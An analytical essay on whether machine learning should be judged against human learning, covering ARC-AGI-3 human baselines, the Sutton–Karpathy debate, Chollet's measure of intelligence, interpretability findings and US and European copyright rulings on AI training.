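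*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends testing enough people who are new to the task and giving them the same trials as the machine. ARC-AGI-3 does well by this standard. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public took part at a centre in San Francisco. They earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and had one attempt at each game they played. The pay was generous enough to make people try. Still, people who live near San Francisco and are free for such a session may not be typical, and usually only about ten participants played each game.

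The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The leaderboard for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, similarly lists humans at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the foundation's own technical paper implies about 53%.

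The score also depends on which person's action count the model is compared with. The foundation first used the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player, partly because one lucky run could set the target. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. A model that takes 40 actions scores 25% against the best player and 56% against the second best. It scores 100% against the median, which the foundation takes as the third of the four finishers, excluding the six people who gave up. If the foundation scored all ten people by the same rule and counted unfinished attempts as zero, their average would be about 40%.

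When the foundation made the switch, scores rose by only about half a percentage point, because the models were completing so few levels. The choice matters much more now that models complete most levels. Fable's 79% is below the median among people who finished each level. But most attempts at the public games ended before the last level, which carries the most weight, so the average person who played would probably have scored lower than Fable.

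## Should machines be judged by how humans learn?

Two researchers can accept every measurement of how people and machines learn and still disagree about which machines learn well. Suppose a system trains on far more text than anyone could read, then proves a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove. A psychologist may call it a poor model of learning, while an engineer calls it the best learner ever built. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what the machine is for.

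### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton thinks a machine should learn as animals do, by acting and seeing what happens. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and knowledge as a set of predictions about that stream. A squirrel that expects a branch to bear its weight soon finds out whether it was right. A language model in pretraining learns to imitate what people wrote. Its guess doesn't affect which word comes next, so Sutton says that it has no real goal, and that without a goal no reply is better than another. Once people start using the model, it also stops receiving the correct answers it learned from.

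Sutton repeated the complaint in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed. He finds it absurd to claim that a system has expert ability when its weights never change in use. Javed illustrates what is missing with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. Javed accepts that some products do update their weights, such as the code editor Cursor, which retrains its autocomplete model on data from many users at once. But a programmer can't use that method to teach her own copy something nobody else wants.

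Their best argument for continual learning is the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any learner, partly because it contains many other learners, so whatever a learner knows is a rough approximation. The learner will do better if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. This argument makes no reference to animals and would hold for a machine that resembled no living thing. Sutton accordingly treats animals as a source of ideas rather than a constraint, which makes them a design model. But when he says that large language models lack intelligence because they don't learn as squirrels do, he is applying a mechanism standard, which the big world hypothesis doesn't support.

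Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes to cure it by combining two methods. In the first, the network learns a separate learning rate for each weight, so that the weights its old knowledge depends on hardly change. The second keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety a network starts with. Sutton and his colleagues have published an algorithm for the second method. Javed says a model would have to train with these methods from the beginning. The combination is still a research plan, which Sutton hopes to have working within a couple of years.

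Sutton's precise claim about animals is that nobody shows them how their muscles should move. A child who is told that the capital of France is Paris hears a sound and has to discover for herself how to produce it. Javed adds that if he copied the exact movements of Sutton's tongue, a different sound would come out. Similarly, a young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song is similar. It has to find the movements by trial and error, so Sutton is right about those. But the memorised song gives the finch a right answer to aim at, which fits Rothschild's suggestion that brains construct their own right answers.

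Sutton also told Patel that psychology recognises no basic learning process called imitation. That is much too strong, at least for people. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, showing that those steps did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them but the children still copied them. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. That may be true for a machine meant to move through trees, but it is hard to see how it could be true for one meant to do mathematics.

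### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, one of the first researchers at OpenAI, replied to Sutton within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agrees that animals do no supervised learning in the strict sense, since nobody operates an animal's body by remote control while it learns. But he doubts that animals show what a machine could learn from scratch, because, as Zador also argued, much of their behaviour is inborn. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program would. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they give a network its start by training it on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting systems as ghosts, made by imitating human documents, and thinks they might become more like animals or end up as different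 from them as planes are from birds.

When Patel interviewed Karpathy about two weeks later, in *Andrej Karpathy*, he pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Genes can't hold the strength of every synapse, he argued, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both, because it fills the network with facts and also builds the internal machinery that lets a model pick up patterns in context. He would like to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on remembered facts when they should be working something out. His answer is plausible, but by giving it he concedes that evolution and pretraining mostly pass on different things.

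Karpathy and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Karpathy thinks humans use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Sutton thinks trial and error and prediction underlie everything, with language as a thin layer on top. Neither has enough evidence to be confident, because neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine computes even in a mouse waiting for sugar water. Karpathy's advice to developers doesn't depend on who is right. He says he wants to build useful things, and that imitating documents is a practical way to start.

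Patel later suggested reconciling the two sides on the Dwarkesh Podcast by describing imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for a single token, since the model makes a guess and immediately learns how good it was. The comparison leaves out what matters most to Sutton, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A chess program that tries a bad move has to play on from the resulting position, while a language model in pretraining gets the next word of the original text whatever it guessed. But a model that has since practised writing programs through reinforcement learning has learned from the consequences of some of its actions, so Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits finished models.

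### Learning the way people do

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues (2017) argued that people learn by building models that explain the world, and that machines should too. A person who learns what a scooter is can name its parts, imagine a new kind of scooter and guess what would happen if a wheel came off. They thought a machine would need an early grasp of physical objects and people's minds, and the ability to combine old ideas into new ones, though they did not insist that all of this be built in.

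Their main example was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had trained a network called DQN on the game for the equivalent of 924 hours, but it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional game tester who had practised for about two. Lake and colleagues thought it more revealing that someone who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately try to do something new, such as lose as fast as possible or beat a friend by only a few points. DQN had learned which actions led to a high score, so it would have needed new training to pursue a different goal.

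Sutton admires natural learners as much as Lake does, but gives nearly the opposite advice. In *The Bitter Lesson*, an influential 2019 essay, he argued that researchers who build human knowledge into their programs usually lose to those who rely on general methods and more computing power. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but that in practice people grow attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning.

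Results since 2017 have favoured Sutton on this point. EfficientZero V2 now does better than the human baseline on average after two hours of play per Atari game, and leading language models can work out the aim of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, though nobody programmed a theory of objects or minds into these systems. Lake and colleagues could reply that the models must have acquired something like these ingredients in training. That may be true, but then their list describes what a good learner ends up with more than how engineers should build one. They also relied on evidence of how people behave and, given how uncertain neuroscience is, were sceptical of rejecting ideas for seeming hard to implement in neurons. Gaps in what we know about synapses therefore do little to weaken their argument.

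François Chollet explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why he equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough data or enough built-in knowledge. Chollet's full definition uses the mathematics of information, but in outline it is an average over many tasks:

intelligence ≈ average of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

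Priors are what the learner knew at the start. An Italian speaker might start Spanish with 6 units of relevant knowledge and need 2 units of study, while a Japanese speaker starts with 1 and needs 7 to reach the same level. The Japanese speaker has studied more than three times as much, but the denominator is 8 for both, so the formula rates them as equally intelligent.

Chollet's measure of learning efficiency accounts for prior knowledge as well as experience, which corrects a fault in the usual standard, which would count only hours of study. But nobody can calculate the measure, because it defines both quantities by the length of the shortest program that would do a certain job, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. For people, nobody knows how much useful knowledge evolution supplied either. As a practical answer, Chollet designed the ARC puzzles,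 which make the starting points of people and machines more alike but not equal.

No learner can beat all others on every conceivable problem, because a bias that helps with some problems hurts with others. Anyone measuring general intelligence therefore has to choose a range of problems, and Chollet deliberately chose the range people deal with. This is a good reason to test machines on human problems, but not to require them to use human methods.

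### Results without resemblance

Many engineers see no need for a machine to learn as people do if it does the job. They gained strong evidence from mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by the rules of logic, regardless of whether the author was a person or how the author learned. Nor was there a human baseline to reach, since nobody had proved the conjecture.

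Sutton responded to this kind of evidence in 2025, when he and Patel discussed models that had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics the rules are known, so a system can work out the consequences of a step without trying it in the world. Nobody can write down all the rules for how a worn motor in a robot's arm will behave, so the robot has to learn by experience. The mathematical results refute the view that only a humanlike learner could make discoveries, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same methods will produce a robot that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

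The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* also points out that computers allow a much richer range of mathematical operations than networks of neurons do. For example, the long short-term memory network uses multiplication to control exactly what it keeps and discards. An engineer who allowed only operations that neurons perform could not use this design.

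Geoffrey Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he suspects backpropagation is a better learning method than the brain's. His reason was that GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though large language models had at most a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion.

Hinton was measuring knowledge per connection, whereas critics of machine learning usually measure knowledge per unit of experience. A twelve-year-old has about 150 trillion synapses and has heard about 100 million words, or 1.5 million synapses per word. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 tokens per weight. The first ratio is crude because synapses do much besides language, but the contrast is enormous. The best way to fit a lot of text into few connections may be a bad way to learn from very little text with many connections,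 so Hinton could be right about the first problem and Sutton about the second.

People who defend the engineering view often say that planes don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* gives two replies. The first is that the Wright brothers studied how birds fly. The second, quoted from a paper, is that aircraft designers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI developers do aim at human-level intelligence.

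Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) make the second reply in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a manifesto whose 27 signatories include several people on the engineering side, such as Yann LeCun and Timothy Lillicrap. They add that an engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds. They propose testing artificial animals against real ones, for example by checking whether an artificial squirrel can jump through trees. This reply is fair up to a point, but "human-level" describes a level of performance, and someone who shares the goal could reach it by another route, as chess programs did.

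The manifesto argued that faster progress in AI requires investment in research that combines it with neuroscience. David Sussillo, one of the signatories, has spent almost two decades as a neuroscientist in the AI industry, at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), presents a more patient view: AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still yield discoveries useful to AI in the long term. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), published in The Transmitter the same week, reports a citation analysis showing that the connection between the fields is real and growing. Citations are evidence that researchers read one another's work, but they can't show whether borrowing from the brain made any machine better.

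Some ideas borrowed from the brain require more neuroscience than others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's great variety of cells could show how to improve AI, but an engineer would have to know which kinds of cell matter for learning and why. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) draws on a much coarser feature of animals, in which a small set of wants such as hunger has lasting control over a far larger cognitive system. The article proposes that AI safety could benefit from a similar arrangement. An engineer could try this without knowing how synapses change. Failure in machines wouldn't disprove the claim about animals, and engineers could use a successful version without proving that it worked for the same reason.

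### Human-centred bias

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two ways of being unfair to machines. One is to mistake poor performance for a lack of competence, which Firestone also warned against. The other is to dismiss a machine's success because it used a method people don't use. Another philosopher, Cameron Buckner, makes the related complaint that critics compare machines with an idealised human.

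An experiment with altered photographs shows how the second bias can mislead. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took small photographs in ten categories and changed each one very slightly, so that a trained network classified a dog, for example, as a cat. They then labelled that picture "cat". To a person, nearly every label looked wrong. But when they trained a new network on these pictures alone, it correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The first network must therefore have learned faint patterns that people can't see but that help to distinguish real cats from real dogs.

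The human way of seeing still matters. Someone who can alter the faint patterns can fool the network, and a passenger in a self-driving car would prefer it to recognise stop signs by features that a prankster can't change without her noticing. People also work better with a machine if they can predict its mistakes, which is easier when the mistakes resemble their own. An engineer can weigh these practical reasons for wanting humanlike learning in some machines against the drawbacks. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using careful experiments and examining a model's internal workings to find out what it does before deciding whether its method is good enough.

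### Two arguments from what we know

Disputes about machine learning often rely on one of two short arguments. The first denies that machines learn:

1. Machines do not learn as humans do.
2. Only something that learns as humans do really learns.
3. Therefore, machines do not really learn.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The first premise is true in some respects. The second is weak because it excludes far too much. A sea slug that withdraws more strongly after a shock has learned something, whether or not people learn that way. It is also unclear which human process should count. In the 1950s the psychologist Brenda Milner asked a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of events, to practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done it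 before. He must have learned the skill by a different process from the one people use to remember events, and both processes are human. Even a single mouse neuron seems to follow two learning rules.

A small network that learned to add shows how different a successful process can be. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained it on clock arithmetic, where numbers start again after reaching a limit. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, and they trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. It went on to get nearly all of the others right. When they examined its weights, they found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using a rule from trigonometry:

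cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

For 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, the angles are 270° and 150°. The rule for the cosine of a sum gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching rule for the sine gives 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. No child adds like this, but the network still learned to add, since it could do sums it had never seen and couldn't do any before training.

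Someone might defend the second premise by naming a particular feature of human learning, such as Sutton's requirement that a learner keep adjusting to what happens. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the comparison with people. If continual adjustment is essential to learning, it is essential for people too, and Sutton has to explain why a student who learned French at school and never improved afterwards didn't learn French. If it is only very useful, then a machine without it has still learned, but has stopped learning.

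A difference in process can still be a warning. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to spot pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some than in others, so a network could do well partly by recognising the hospital. The problem is that this link between hospital and pneumonia doesn't hold elsewhere, and a student doctor who relied on it would be making the same mistake.

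The second argument starts from ignorance:

1. To know that two processes differ, we must know how both of them work.
2. We do not know how humans learn.
3. Therefore, we cannot say that machines learn differently.

Showing that a machine learns differently from humans doesn't require a theory of human learning. One well-established fact about brains is enough, if it is false of the machine. For example, backpropagation sends errors back through the connections that carried signals forward, which synapses generally can't do. Developers can also copy everything a model has learned to another computer by copying its weights, and nobody can do that with a brain.

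The second premise is also too sweeping. We know that experience changes synapses and that spaced practice improves memory, but we don't know how the brain decides which synapses to change, and this limits what anyone can claim about that process. The brain might use different machinery and a different procedure from backpropagation, yet solve the same problem by making very similar corrections. Anyone who says that machines learn differently should therefore specify whether they mean the problem, the procedure or the machinery, which are Marr's three levels of analysis.

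Our limited understanding of human learning weakens claims that machines learn as we do just as much as claims that they don't. When critics say that a chatbot only predicts the next word, people sometimes reply that perhaps humans do too. That may be true, but the fact that nobody has ruled it out is not evidence for it.

### Reading, training and copyright

American judges have had to decide whether the comparison with human learning matters in law. Authors sued AI companies for copying their books to train language models, and the companies relied on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other that the training at issue was fair use, but they disagreed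 sharply about whether training resembles reading.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the company's models to a reader who wants to be a writer. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), reports that he called training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, he added that the models trained on books to create something different and not to replace them. When the authors complained that the models would produce competing books, Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well could do that too.

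Alsup didn't extend this protection to the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated books. His *Order on Fair Use* records that the company downloaded at least five million copies from one pirate site in 2021 and two million from another in 2022. He held that training did not excuse the piracy, much as a wish to learn doesn't excuse stealing a textbook. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, so no appeal court reviewed the comparison with readers.

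Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* reports that he called it "inapt" because teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works in very little time. Legal Newsline quotes him as writing that no earlier use of copyrighted books had anything like the same potential to flood the market. He still ruled for Meta. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) explains that he considered this kind of harm "highly relevant" but found that the plaintiffs had not shown it.

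Neither judge's reasoning depended on how brains or networks learn. Alsup compared purposes and results, which he could do partly because the authors hadn't claimed that the models' output copied their books. His argument would be no weaker if the brain turned out to use nothing like backpropagation. Chhabria was concerned with how much a model can write and how cheaply. His objection would apply equally to a machine that learned from books exactly as a child does but could then write a million novels a year.

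The Copyright Office had come closer to an argument about mechanism a month earlier, in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It contrasted the imperfect impressions people keep of what they read with the perfect copies developers make for training. The contrast is accurate, though those copies are in the training data, and a model's weights usually retain much less. The office's stronger point was that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. A student who photocopies a whole textbook may still infringe copyright. So even a perfect likeness between machine and human learning wouldn't settle the question in the companies' favour.

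Two European rulings in November 2025 depended on what a model's weights contain, which researchers can at least partly determine by testing the model. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce them almost word for word. In London, the High Court decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, since its weights did not store the photographs it had trained on. The two courts applied different laws to different models, so the decisions don't strictly conflict. Neither court had to examine how people store songs in memory, because remembering a song doesn't infringe copyright.
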